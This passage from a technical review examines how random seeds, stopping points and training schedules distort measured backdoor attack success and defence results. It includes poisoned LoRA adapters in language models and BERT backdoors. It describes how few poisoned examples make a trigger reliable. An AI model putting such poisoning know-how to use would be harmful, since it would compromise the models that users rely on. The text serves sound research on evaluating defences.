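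| Poisoned examples | Mean ASR (%) | SD across seeds (points) | Most that flips allow (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 30.6 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| 17 | 39.4 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| 18 | 45.6 | 13.9 | 6.4 |
| 19 | 56.1 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 72.8 | 17.1 | 5.7 |
| 21 | 78.9 | 15.5 | 5.3 |
| 22 | 68.9 | 21.7 | 6.0 |
| 23 | 91.7 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 24 | 93.9 | 6.4 | 3.1 |

The average attack success rate (ASR) rises gradually with the number of examples. At 18, 20, 21 and 22 examples, the standard deviation is two to four times what chance in the small test set would produce, so the adapters (the small sets of weights that LoRA trains) really differed in how well they had learned the trigger. At 15 to 17 and at 19, the small test set could account for most of the spread. Three seeds give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, so it is uncertain exactly where the standard deviation peaks.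 The drop in average ASR from 21 to 22 examples is probably seed noise. Average clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% throughout.

Lelle attributes the large spread to the choice of examples to poison, arguing that the model learns the trigger better from some random selections than from others. That is plausible, but the same seed also set the adapter's initial weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment cannot separate the three possible causes.

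The sensitive range depends on the model. With five poisoned examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 0% in its single run, while a 7-billion-parameter version had ASRs of 3.3%, 15.0% and 58.3% with three seeds. With 15 examples, the smaller model averaged 31.1%, and the larger model reached at least 91.7% with all three seeds.

An intermediate ASR does not always vary widely between seeds. Lelle also trained smaller adapters, of rank 8 instead of 16. With 25 poisoned examples, their ASR averaged 52.8% and differed little between seeds.

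### Why the seed matters most near the threshold

A simple model, similar to the one for safety margins in certified robustness, explains most of this pattern. The trigger pushes the network towards the attacker's answer, the rest of the input pushes it towards the correct one, and the attack succeeds if the trigger's push is stronger. If a new seed slightly strengthens or weakens the trigger's push on every input, the attack success rate (ASR) therefore changes most when the two pushes are nearly equal on many inputs.

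If $p$ is the ASR as a fraction, its log-odds are $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. When a new seed shifts the log-odds by a small amount $u$, the ASR changes by about

$$\Delta p\approx p(1-p)\,u.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at an ASR of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. Calculated exactly, a one-unit increase in log-odds raises an ASR of 50% to 73%, but an ASR of 99% only to 99.6% and an ASR of 1% only to 2.7%. More poisoned examples or a larger model would raise the log-odds, and a subtler trigger would lower them. The size of the shift can also vary between set-ups, which would explain why the rank-8 adapters agreed so closely at about 50%.

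Under the model, networks with ASRs near 100%, such as 94% and 99%, may also have learned the trigger to quite different degrees. The eight successful WaNet installations span only 5 percentage points in ASR, while the three weak ones span 38. In log-odds, however, the successful ones range from 2.7 to 4.4 and the weak ones from −0.5 to 1.1, so the two groups are about equally spread out.

### Repeated runs after a defence

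These hidden differences may reappear when someone applies a defence. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues planted BadNets in 14 networks with different seeds by poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10. Before any defence, ASR was 96% to 97%. They tried several defences on each network and counted the backdoor as removed if ASR fell to 5% or below. Fine-tuning trains the network further on clean images. Fine-pruning switches off some of the network's channels (internal feature detectors) before fine-tuning it. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) tries to find and switch off the neurons that carry the backdoor.

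| Defence | Networks cleared | Mean ASR after (%) | Highest ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 0 of 14 | 85.6 | 94.0 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 1 of 14 | 61.3 | 91.4 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 14 of 14 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Fine-pruning, 20% of channels | 10 of 14 | 6.2 | 31.8 |
| Fine-pruning, 30% of channels | 14 of 14 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| ANP | 3 of 14 | 50.9 | 96.5 |

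Defences have thresholds too, since fine-tuning worked on every network at a learning rate of 0.05 and on none at 0.01. ANP removed the backdoor from three networks but left it essentially intact in at least one, so a single run could have suggested either that ANP works or that it fails. The results vary partly because the networks differ and partly because the defences involve random choices, including which clean images are used.

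In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found similar instability across a wider range of methods. They ran ten independent trials of each defence against BadNets on CIFAR-100, with 0.5% of the images poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. The attack may be unstable at such a low poisoning rate, and ASR measured only after the defence cannot separate fluctuation in how well the backdoor was installed from fluctuation caused by the defence.

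### What a mean and standard deviation leave out

Abad and colleagues recommend repeating runs and reporting the mean with measures of spread, such as the standard deviation and interquartile range. This would clearly improve on single runs, but these statistics can still misrepresent an attack that sometimes fails.

The eleven WaNet installations have a mean ASR of about 86% and a standard deviation of about 20 points. No network had an ASR near 86%; the closest were 75.1% and 93.8%. A bell curve with this mean and spread would put about a quarter of networks above 100%, which is impossible. The median is at least 93.8% and doesn't reflect the failures.

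A count describes these results better. Eight of eleven installations had an ASR of at least 90%, and the other three reached 36.9%, 64.1% and 75.1%. Any cut-off between 75.1% and 93.8% gives the same count. The choice of cut-off would matter more for Lelle's adapters, whose average ASR took values throughout the range from 31% to 94%.

With three seeds, researchers can list every result. Seeds at 38%, 84% and 84% have almost the same mean and the same standard deviation as seeds at 54%, 54% and 100%, but the attack worked well on two seeds in the first set and only one in the second. Readers cannot tell from Lelle's mean and standard deviation at 22 examples which pattern the three adapters followed.

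Reporting only the best run hides failures. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in models such as BERT before users fine-tuned them. Their attack ties each trigger to a fixed internal representation, and the user's newly initialised output layer determines which label that representation leads to. With five fine-tuning seeds, the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100% in most cases, but the label that a given trigger produced changed with the seed. They reported the best ASR for each label across seeds, which shows what the attack can achieve, but an attacker who picks one trigger in advance cannot count on getting the intended label.

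### How a failed installation flatters a defence

Lelle's adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples had ASRs of 0%, 0% and 1.7% before any defence, so a defence that did nothing would pass the 5% test on all three. Attacks that only partly fail are harder to spot. If a defence lowers ASR to 4% on the WaNet network from seed 8, it has removed a backdoor that worked 36.9% of the time, which may be much easier than removing one that worked 98% of the time.

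Failed installations can also decide a comparison between two defences. Suppose both are useless, and a researcher tests each on its own newly trained WaNet network. If 3 in 11 installations fail, a rate that eleven runs establish only roughly, the chance that exactly one of the two networks is a failure is

$$2\times\frac{3}{11}\times\frac{8}{11}\approx 40\%.$$

The defence with the failed network would then appear 19 to 62 points better, based on the ASRs Xu and colleagues measured.

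Xu and colleagues guard against this by requiring an attack success rate of at least 90% before the defence is applied. They also checked six papers that introduced widely used defences or the benchmark's rating, and found that none had such a requirement or reported how many seeds produced a working backdoor. The requirement suits claims about defences, because those claims concern backdoors that exist. For claims about an attack, the failed seeds are part of the result, and leaving them out would change WaNet's record from eight successes in eleven to eight in eight.

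A weakly installed backdoor can also make an attack look stealthy. In their seed check, Tajalli and colleagues measured how strongly the trigger acts through influential channels. The two weaker WaNet networks scored 5.5 and 6.6, and the other three scored 8.9 to 9.6. A researcher who trained only one of the weaker two would have concluded that WaNet leaves a fainter trace than it usually does.

A failed backdoor installation can instead make a detector look worse than it is, because the detector may be right to find nothing. Abad and colleagues recorded low detection rates for two attacks on MNIST and attributed them to the attacks' low ASR. Lelle's detector, which tries many possible trigger phrases, gave the adapter trained with five poisoned examples almost the same scores as a clean one. If every model trained on poisoned data were treated as backdoored, this result would be classed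 as a miss, even though the adapter contained no working backdoor.

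## How measured robustness moves from epoch to epoch within one run

A training run can produce a checkpoint after every epoch, each with its own clean accuracy and robustness, but a paper usually reports only one checkpoint. The choice of checkpoint matters little once the results level off. But robustness can change sharply between neighbouring epochs while clean accuracy hardly changes or even improves.

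### One backdoor at three stopping points

In vertical federated learning, organisations that hold different information about the same people, such as credit records and health data, train a shared model without exchanging raw data. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents BVBench, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences in this setting. On the Vehicle dataset, the success rate of one attack, BAEVFL, fell from 100% to 0% within two consecutive epochs and was back at 100% two epochs later. Changing the seed added more variation.

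Suppose three teams repeated this run with the same code, data and seed but stopped at different points. The first team stopped just before the drop and would report that the attack always works. The second stopped when the success rate was at its lowest point and would report that the attack never works. The third stopped after the recovery and would agree with the first, and neither would know about the failure in between.

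Zhao and colleagues do not explain the swings. The network may have given every triggered input the same class, and if that class changed during training, the ASR for a fixed target would jump between 0% and 100%. This would fit another of their results, that BAEVFL's ASR on Vehicle averaged 33.33% with each of the three classes as the target. An ASR of 100% for one target and 0% for the other two gives exactly that average. This is only a guess, because other combinations of results could give the same average.

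### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training attacks each batch of images before using it to adjust the weights. This is slow with the multi-step PGD attack, since training with ten steps takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training. Fast adversarial training uses a single-step attack instead, usually FGSM. But partway through training, the network may suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step one. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) called this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*.

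The outcome depended on where the training attack started and how far it moved. The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10, with step sizes on the 0–255 colour scale. The runs that stopped early ended when robustness to PGD, measured on a small batch of training images, collapsed.

| Single-step attack used in training | Stopped early? | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
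| Starts at the original image, step of 8 | No | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Starts at the original image, step of 8 | Yes | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| Starts at a random point, step of 10 | No | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Starts at a random point, step of 16 | No | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Starts at a random point, step of 16 | Yes | 70.93 | 40.38 |

The two collapsed networks had the highest clean accuracy, so selecting by clean accuracy would have picked a network with no robustness. The FGSM-trained networks of Pham, Kim and colleagues resisted FGSM but scored below 0.1% against PGD, so they had probably collapsed in the same way.

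In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) found that a random start and a moderate step delay the collapse but do not prevent it. They planned 100 epochs for each of 25 seeds and stopped each run when it collapsed. No run got past epoch 70. The method had looked reliable partly because researchers had used it for short runs.

Li and colleagues also compared two 30-epoch runs. One collapsed at around epoch 26 and never recovered, while the other looked healthy at every epoch. When they measured robustness every 10 batches over the last five epochs, the second run turned out to have collapsed too, but it had recovered within a few batches. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has about 390 batches of the size they used, so a test at the end of each epoch can easily miss such a brief collapse. If a run happened to end during one, the collapse would look permanent.

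The random start may sometimes let the single-step attack find a harmful direction again, after which training can restore robustness. To test whether this recovery was what mattered, researchers removed the random start and switched to multi-step PGD training for a few batches whenever robust accuracy dropped on held-out images. The network's robustness collapsed several times but recovered, and the network was robust at the end of training.

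### What happens during a collapse

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a run of plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan retrained the network, saving a checkpoint every 25 batches, and found that the fall took only 75 batches.

In another comparison, of two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and the PGD attack, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The training attack had become harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Even a three-step PGD attack did not reveal the collapse, since accuracy under it rose to 86%.

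Pan then mixed the weights of a robust network and a collapsed one in varying proportions. Along the path between them, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robustness fell by 69–77%. Since the loss barely changes, training does almost nothing to reverse the drift.

Plain FGSM training collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three seeds. If the runs had stopped at epoch 18, all three networks would have seemed robust. Repeating a run with new seeds does not reveal a problem that always begins after the stopping point. With a stronger method that Pan designed, results varied by seed, with two of four runs ending at about 50.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and the other two at about 7.5%.

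Pan's remedy uses a running average of the weights. After each batch, the program updates the average $\bar w$ using the current weights $w$:

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w.$$

After a collapse lasting 75 batches, the weights from those batches make up less than 4% of the averaged weights, so the averaged network can still be robust. Pan resets the training weights to this average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. With these resets, all four runs ended with AutoAttack accuracies between 50.2% and 50.6%.

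Four successes with the guard against two without it is weak evidence that the guard helps, because it acted in only one of the four runs. Another seed, which had collapsed without the guard, stayed robust in the guarded series even though the guard never acted. Pan notes that adding measurements during training can change which seeds collapse, because it disturbs the sequence of random numbers. Pan also calculates that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. A matched test of two runs that were identical up to epoch 18 is more convincing. In one, a guard with an 8-point threshold reset the weights in time, and the network reached 50.61%. The other used a 10-point threshold, which delayed the reset by one epoch, and the network ended at 7.94%.

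### Robust overfitting

Networks trained against multi-step attacks usually avoid a sudden collapse, but their robustness can decline over many epochs. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this robust overfitting. The network gets better at resisting attacks on its training images but worse at resisting the same attacks on test images. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, which can be detected by running a stronger attack on the training images, robust overfitting appears only on images outside the training set.

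Rice and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Its robust error, the share of test images it misclassified under attack, reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut. It averaged 51.4% over the last five epochs, 8.2 points above that low, while error on unattacked images fell from 13.9% to 13.4%. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the robust error curve smoother, but neither they nor larger networks prevented the rise.

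On ImageNet, robust error rose by 22.8 points, from 62.7% at the best checkpoint to 85.5% at the end. This figure is less precise than the one for CIFAR-10, because robust error had a standard deviation of 8.87 points over the last five epochs, compared with 0.41 on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues had continued training a published network that started with a robust error of 66.4%, and the rise from that starting point is 19.1 points. Both rises are more than twice the ImageNet standard deviation. The standard deviations describe epochs within one run and don't show how much the rise would vary between seeds.

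*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) looked at the test images that a network classified correctly under attack at its best checkpoint but not at its last. Without an attack, the last checkpoint still classified more than 95% of them correctly, but smaller changes to the images were now enough to make it misclassify them. The problem also occurs with newer training methods. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found large losses of robustness between the best and last checkpoints in several runs with Muon, a recent rule for updating weights.

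### Comparing the best checkpoint with the last

Robust overfitting had affected comparisons between methods. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and for its attacked version. Many researchers saw its low robust error as a substantial advance over plain PGD training. But its public code trained for 76 epochs and cut the learning rate at epoch 75, so training stopped near the point where robustness usually peaks. Rice and colleagues trained both methods for longer on CIFAR-10, with the following results.

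| Training method | Robust error at the best checkpoint (%) | Robust error at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| TRADES | 45.0 | 50.6 |

Plain PGD training is 1.8 points ahead of TRADES when each is measured at its best checkpoint, but TRADES is 0.8 points ahead at the end of training. Comparing TRADES at its best with plain training at its end would give TRADES a lead of 6.4 points, mostly because of the different stopping points. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent gains over plain PGD training. None of the regularisation and augmentation techniques they tried, when trained to the end, did better than early stopping.

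Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) disagreed about TRADES in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They applied early stopping to both methods and used stronger attacks for the final test. Plain adversarial training averaged 50.80% robust accuracy over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and TRADES reached 51.91%. The TRADES figure came from the better of two runs, but the gap of nearly five standard deviations is too large for that selection to explain. TRADES probably improves robustness in this setting, but only by about one point.

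### How generated images change the curve

One common explanation for robust overfitting is that the training set is too small. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, enlarged CIFAR-10 with images from a diffusion model. Each epoch still contained 50,000 images, a mix of original and generated ones, so training took no longer. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for 400-epoch runs.

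| Generated images | Best epoch | Accuracy at best epoch (%) | Accuracy at last epoch (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | +0.01 |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.27 | 64.16 | −0.11 |

As the number of generated images grew, the best epoch moved towards the end of training and the decline after it almost disappeared. This fits the explanation that the network was memorising its training images. About 70% of the images in each epoch were generated, so over 400 epochs the network trained on each generated image about 280 times when there were 50,000 of them, but only about 28 times when there were 500,000.

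In separate runs with larger batches and 20 million generated images, longer training raised accuracy at the last epoch from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.30% after 2,400. Without generated images, a 400-epoch run lost 9.68 points between its best and last epochs. Wang and colleagues repeated only one setting, with five seeds, and found a standard deviation of 0.12 points. The changes of about 0.1 points in the table could therefore be noise, but the losses of 5 points or more are too large to be noise.

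A stopping rule that suits one training set can therefore fail on another. Stopping at epoch 91 gave the most robust network when training used no generated images, but with 20 million generated images it would end training long before robustness peaks.

### Noise, trend and collapse

In these experiments, measured robustness fluctuates around a steady level, follows a lasting trend or collapses suddenly, and each pattern calls for different treatment. Rice and colleagues saw the first pattern when they added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10. Training had converged, but robust error on test images kept fluctuating, averaging 47.1% with a standard deviation of 4.32 points over the last five epochs. The lasting trend is robust overfitting, and the sudden collapse is catastrophic overfitting. BAEVFL also collapsed suddenly, but then recovered.

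A mean and standard deviation over late epochs do not always distinguish the patterns, as this invented example shows.

| Pattern | Robust accuracy in the last five epochs (%) | Mean (%) | SD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around a level | 50, 54, 46, 52, 48 | 50 | 3.2 |
| Lasting trend | 54, 52, 50, 48, 46 | 50 | 3.2 |
| Sudden collapse | 62, 63, 62, 63, 0 | 50 | 28.0 |

The first two rows contain the same numbers in a different order. In the noisy run, 50% is a good estimate of robustness after another epoch. In the declining run, robustness has already fallen below 50% and will probably fall further in the next epoch. In the third row, no checkpoint is close to 50%.

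Averaging over late epochs can reduce only the noise. If measured robustness at each of $k$ epochs fluctuates independently around the same level with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. For the run with unlabelled photographs, averaging five epochs would reduce the standard deviation from 4.32 points to about 1.9. The true reduction is probably smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints tend to resemble each other.

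Averaging the last few epochs doesn't remove a trend. If robustness falls by $b$ points per epoch, the mean of the last $k$ epochs is only $b(k-1)/2$ points above the final value. The CIFAR-10 run lost 8.2 points over about 100 epochs, or roughly 0.08 per epoch, so a five-epoch average would differ from the last value by less than 0.2 points. The average accurately describes the end of the run, but it doesn't show that an earlier checkpoint was 8 points better.

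After an attack collapses, its average attack success rate (ASR) depends mainly on how many epochs from before the collapse the average includes. If an attack repeatedly fails and recovers, as BAEVFL did, the average over many epochs can estimate its expected ASR at a random stopping point. Readers still need the curve to see that individual checkpoints are close to 0% or 100%.

Averaging the weights during training produces a new network. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, it raised peak robust accuracy by 1.41 points and kept accuracy near that peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less. It can also delay a collapse. Pan examined 11 collapsing CIFAR-10 runs released with *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), a comparison of more than twenty fast training methods. In four runs, the averaged network collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the unaveraged one, and in the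 other seven it did not collapse within the 100 epochs. But weight averaging did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the averaged network eventually drifted in the same direction as the unaveraged one.

### Choosing a checkpoint without using the test set

Choosing the checkpoint with the best test-set score and reporting that score overstates its robustness, because part of the score is luck with those particular images. The bias grows with the number of checkpoints and the amount of noise, so comparisons can favour a method with noisier scores.

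Choosing the checkpoint by its robust accuracy on a validation set of images held out from training avoids this bias, because the test set is then used only to evaluate the chosen checkpoint. Rice and colleagues tried this with 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The chosen checkpoint had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself. The gap was small because robustness changed by several points during training, so even 1,000 images were enough to locate the peak.

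The validation score has to measure the kind of robustness the paper will report. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* studies networks that must resist several kinds of attack, and recommends choosing the checkpoint that resists all of them best on validation images. Choosing by clean accuracy would often favour a late or collapsed checkpoint.

The validation attack also has to be strong enough to reveal when a network has little real robustness. Pan and Yao chose checkpoints by accuracy under 10-step PGD on 1,000 validation images. The three networks chosen this way for one method, ELLE, averaged 50.74% accuracy under the same attack on the test set, with a standard deviation of 3.46 points. Under AutoAttack they averaged 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. These figures imply that every network scored at least 45% under 10-step PGD, but at least one scored below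 18% under AutoAttack.

In one of Pan's collapsed runs, accuracy stayed at 59% on validation images under 10-step PGD but fell to 25.6% on test images under 50-step PGD. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation distribution, although the longer test attack could explain part of the gap. Using a validation set to choose a checkpoint avoids the bias of choosing it on test images, but a final test with stronger attacks is still necessary.

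Choosing the best checkpoint is reasonable for a defender, who can save every checkpoint and deploy the most robust one. An attacker often can't choose, because in vertical federated learning the organisation that holds the labels runs the training and decides when it ends. BAEVFL's attack success rate at its best epoch therefore overstates what an attacker could count on, even if the researcher finds that epoch with a validation set.

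## What happens when methods are compared after short training

A method's performance after short training depends on how fast it learns as well as on the level it would eventually reach. When two methods learn at different speeds, the training budget can determine which one performs better.

### Speed and endpoint

In an invented example, two methods reach the following accuracies, in percent, after $t$ epochs:

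$$A(t)=80\left(1-e^{-t/5}\right),\qquad B(t)=95\left(1-e^{-t/15}\right).$$

Method A levels off at 80% and method B at 95%, but A makes the first 63% of its total gain in 5 epochs, while B takes 15.

| Epoch | Accuracy of A (%) | Accuracy of B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.6 | 26.9 |
| 10 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| 20 | 78.5 | 70.0 |
| 27 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| 40 | 80.0 | 88.4 |
| 60 | 80.0 | 93.3 |

A leads by 23 points at epoch 10, but the curves cross shortly after epoch 27, and B leads by 13 points at epoch 60. Each result is correct for that length of training, but it would be a mistake to use the epoch-10 result to choose a method for long training.

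Running more seeds at epoch 10 would not correct this mistake. Suppose accuracy at that point varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. With three seeds per method, a 95% confidence interval for A's lead is roughly 23 ± 8 points, and with 30 seeds it is 23 ± 2.5. Write $D_t$ for A's true lead at epoch $t$, $\hat D_{10}$ for the lead measured at epoch 10 with $n$ seeds per method, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation between seeds. As an estimate of the lead at epoch 60, the measurement has an expected squared error of

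$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat D_{10}-D_{60})^2\right]=(D_{10}-D_{60})^2+\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Extra seeds shrink only the second term. The first stays at about 36², so the wrong long-run ranking looks increasingly certain as the researcher adds seeds.

Many pairs of learning curves never cross, and for those pairs a short comparison ranks the methods correctly even if the margin is wrong. The scores at epoch 10 don't show whether two curves will cross, but their slopes are some evidence. At that point B is still gaining 3.3 points per epoch and A only 2.2.

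Training length has also affected published comparisons of adversarially trained networks. Wang and colleagues compare CIFAR-10 results from runs of 110 to 2,400 epochs. After 400 epochs, one of their networks had a robust accuracy of 63.35%, about the same as the 63.38% of an earlier network of the same design trained for 2,000 epochs. Their longest run of that design scored four points higher, far more than seed noise could explain. Training length accounts for only part of that gain, because the run also used larger batches and 20 times as many generated images. Longer training can also reduce robustness, through robust overfitting.

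### A learning-rate schedule made for a longer run

A shortened run can also keep a learning-rate schedule designed for a longer one. The original code for the WaNet backdoor attack trains for 1,000 epochs and cuts the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. BackdoorBench shortened the run to 100 epochs but kept these milestones, so training ends before the first cut takes effect. Xu and colleagues found the same mismatch in two more of the benchmark's 16 attacks, BppAttack and Input-Aware, whose original runs lasted 1,000 and 600 epochs. The other 13 attacks lower the learning rate during training.

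The mismatch leaves the networks undertrained. On BackdoorBench's public leaderboard, the networks attacked with these three methods had the lowest clean accuracy in 30 of the 31 CIFAR settings with poisoning rates of 5% or less. This distorts the benchmark's measure of how much clean accuracy a network loses to a defence. Fine-tuning is further training, so it can raise an undertrained network's clean accuracy and make the measured loss negative.

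To find out how much of the accuracy lost under a defence comes from removing a backdoor, Xu and colleagues trained a control for each network. The control had the same seed, training recipe and schedule but at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor. They then ran the same defences on the control, where any change in accuracy could not have come from removing a backdoor.

They trained eleven seeds on CIFAR-10 for each combination of two attacks, WaNet and BadNets, and two learning-rate schedules, one constant and one falling along a cosine curve. The table shows the average accuracy the twins lost under three defences: fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation (NAD), which trains the network to match the internal attention patterns of a fine-tuned copy. Negative values are gains in accuracy.

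| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before defence (%) | Cost of defence (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Constant (as shipped) | 91.50 | −1.84 | −2.18 to −1.50 |
| WaNet | Annealed | 94.18 | +0.78 | +0.70 to +0.87 |
| BadNets | Annealed (as shipped) | 93.71 | +0.50 | +0.42 to +0.59 |
| BadNets | Constant | 91.09 | −2.08 | −2.40 to −1.76 |

Changing the schedule reversed the sign of the effect for both attacks. The sign followed the schedule in all 44 twins when results were averaged over the three defences. Xu and colleagues recorded this prediction before they ran the swapped combinations, but they kept the record themselves instead of filing it with an outside registry.

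The reversal happens because fine-tuning brings these networks to roughly the same accuracy, whatever accuracy they start from. In the seeds used for this check, the four groups of twins started up to 3.07 points apart and finished within 0.21 points of one another, near 93.5%. A twin that starts at 91.5% therefore gains about two points, and one that starts at 94.2% loses about half a point.

Fine-tuning does more than supply the missing annealing. About three quarters of the gain for WaNet's undertrained twins came in the first five epochs of fine-tuning, when the fine-tuning learning rate had barely started to fall. Xu and colleagues first thought the defence was completing the annealing, but dropped that explanation after seeing this result.

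The results changed less for the poisoned networks than for the twins. As shipped, the three defences appeared to raise the accuracy of WaNet's poisoned networks by 3.07 points (interval 2.73 to 3.42). With annealing, the gain shrank to 0.25 points (interval −0.16 to 0.66). The schedule therefore accounts for most of the apparent benefit, but correcting it did not reveal a clear loss of accuracy.

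### The same effect in other set-ups

Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect in BackdoorBox, a separate toolkit. Its WaNet example trains for 200 epochs and lowers the learning rate at epochs 150 and 180. They cut the run to 100 epochs and trained five seeds with the original learning-rate schedule and five with the drops moved to epochs 50 and 75. The twins averaged 82.83% accuracy with the original schedule and 91.44% with the new one.

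| Defence in BackdoorBox | Cost with old milestones (points) | Cost with moved milestones (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −6.10 (−7.67 to −4.52) | +0.01 (−0.03 to +0.04) |
| NAD | −7.23 (−8.82 to −5.63) | +0.81 (+0.67 to +0.95) |
| Pruning without retraining | +3.44 (+0.83 to +6.06) | +1.69 (+0.51 to +2.87) |

Pruning served as a control because it involves no further training and so could not repair the undertrained counterparts. It lowered accuracy under both schedules. The accuracy gain from fine-tuning can be misleading. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the undertrained poisoned networks by 8.24 points but did not remove the backdoor from any of them.

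The effect also changed sign on CIFAR-100 and with a different network design, VGG19-BN. On VGG19-BN, however, fine-tuning did not bring all the twins to the same level. Those that started low finished at 91.72%, and those that started high finished at 90.44%.

Training length had a similar effect when the schedule type stayed the same. Xu and colleagues trained BadNets for 30, 60 and 100 epochs with BackdoorBench's cosine schedule, using three seeds per length.

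| Epochs of training | Twin's accuracy before defence (%) | Cost of fine-tuning to the twin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 89.35 | −2.84 (−3.56 to −2.11) |
| 60 | 92.92 | −0.33 (−0.61 to −0.06) |
| 100 | 93.76 | +0.12 (−0.18 to +0.43) |

All nine poisoned networks learned the backdoor, so checking the attack success rate (ASR) would not have shown that the short runs were undertrained. Xu and colleagues describe these networks as fully annealed, but they also report that BackdoorBench's trainer spreads its cosine schedule over 100 epochs by default, even when a run is shorter. If that default applied here, the 30-epoch runs ended with the learning rate still at about 79% of its peak, and the results in the table reflect missing annealing as well as fewer epochs.

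### Published claims and rankings

Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose backdoor defences to see whether the mismatch had affected other research. Two of the papers made claims about accuracy that depended on the undertrained networks.

TSBD, a 2024 defence that resets some weights and then fine-tunes, had a reported average accuracy of 91.70% over eight attacks, compared with 91.34% for the undefended networks. Without two of those attacks, WaNet and Input-Aware, TSBD's average is lower than that of the undefended networks, at 91.21% against 91.46%. When Xu and colleagues ran TSBD's code on WaNet, it raised the accuracy of poisoned networks by 2.90 points under the schedule supplied with the code. With annealing, it lowered accuracy by 0.43 points, with an interval that included zero.

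CGD is a 2025 defence that filters out suspicious images before fine-tuning. The CGD paper reported a gain of 3.4 points on WaNet and credited it to finding and unlearning poisoned images. In the rerun, CGD gained 3.69 points with its released training schedule and 1.00 with annealing. Matching networks with no backdoor gained 2.43 points under the released schedule, about two thirds of the poisoned networks' gain, so most of the improvement under that schedule did not depend on unlearning poisoned images.

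A third paper, on the PDB defence, reported an average gain that came entirely from two attacks, WaNet and BppAttack. Xu and colleagues did not swap schedules in that setting, so their evidence there is only correlational. One person judged all 48 papers, and no second reader checked the decisions. The findings undermine particular claims about accuracy but leave open whether these defences remove backdoors.

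The benchmark's overall rating had hidden the problem. With $\Delta A$ for the fall in ASR and $\Delta Q$ for the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions, the rating is

$$\text{DER}=\tfrac12\left[\max(0,\Delta A)-\max(0,\Delta Q)+1\right].$$

If accuracy rises, $\Delta Q$ is negative and the formula replaces it with zero. An implausible gain of three points therefore gives the same result as no change in accuracy.

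The ranking of eight defences against WaNet hardly changed when Xu and colleagues corrected the training schedule, with only 3 of the 28 pairs switching order. All the defences start from the same poisoned networks, so a low starting accuracy has a similar effect on how much accuracy each one loses, and that effect largely cancels when researchers compare them.

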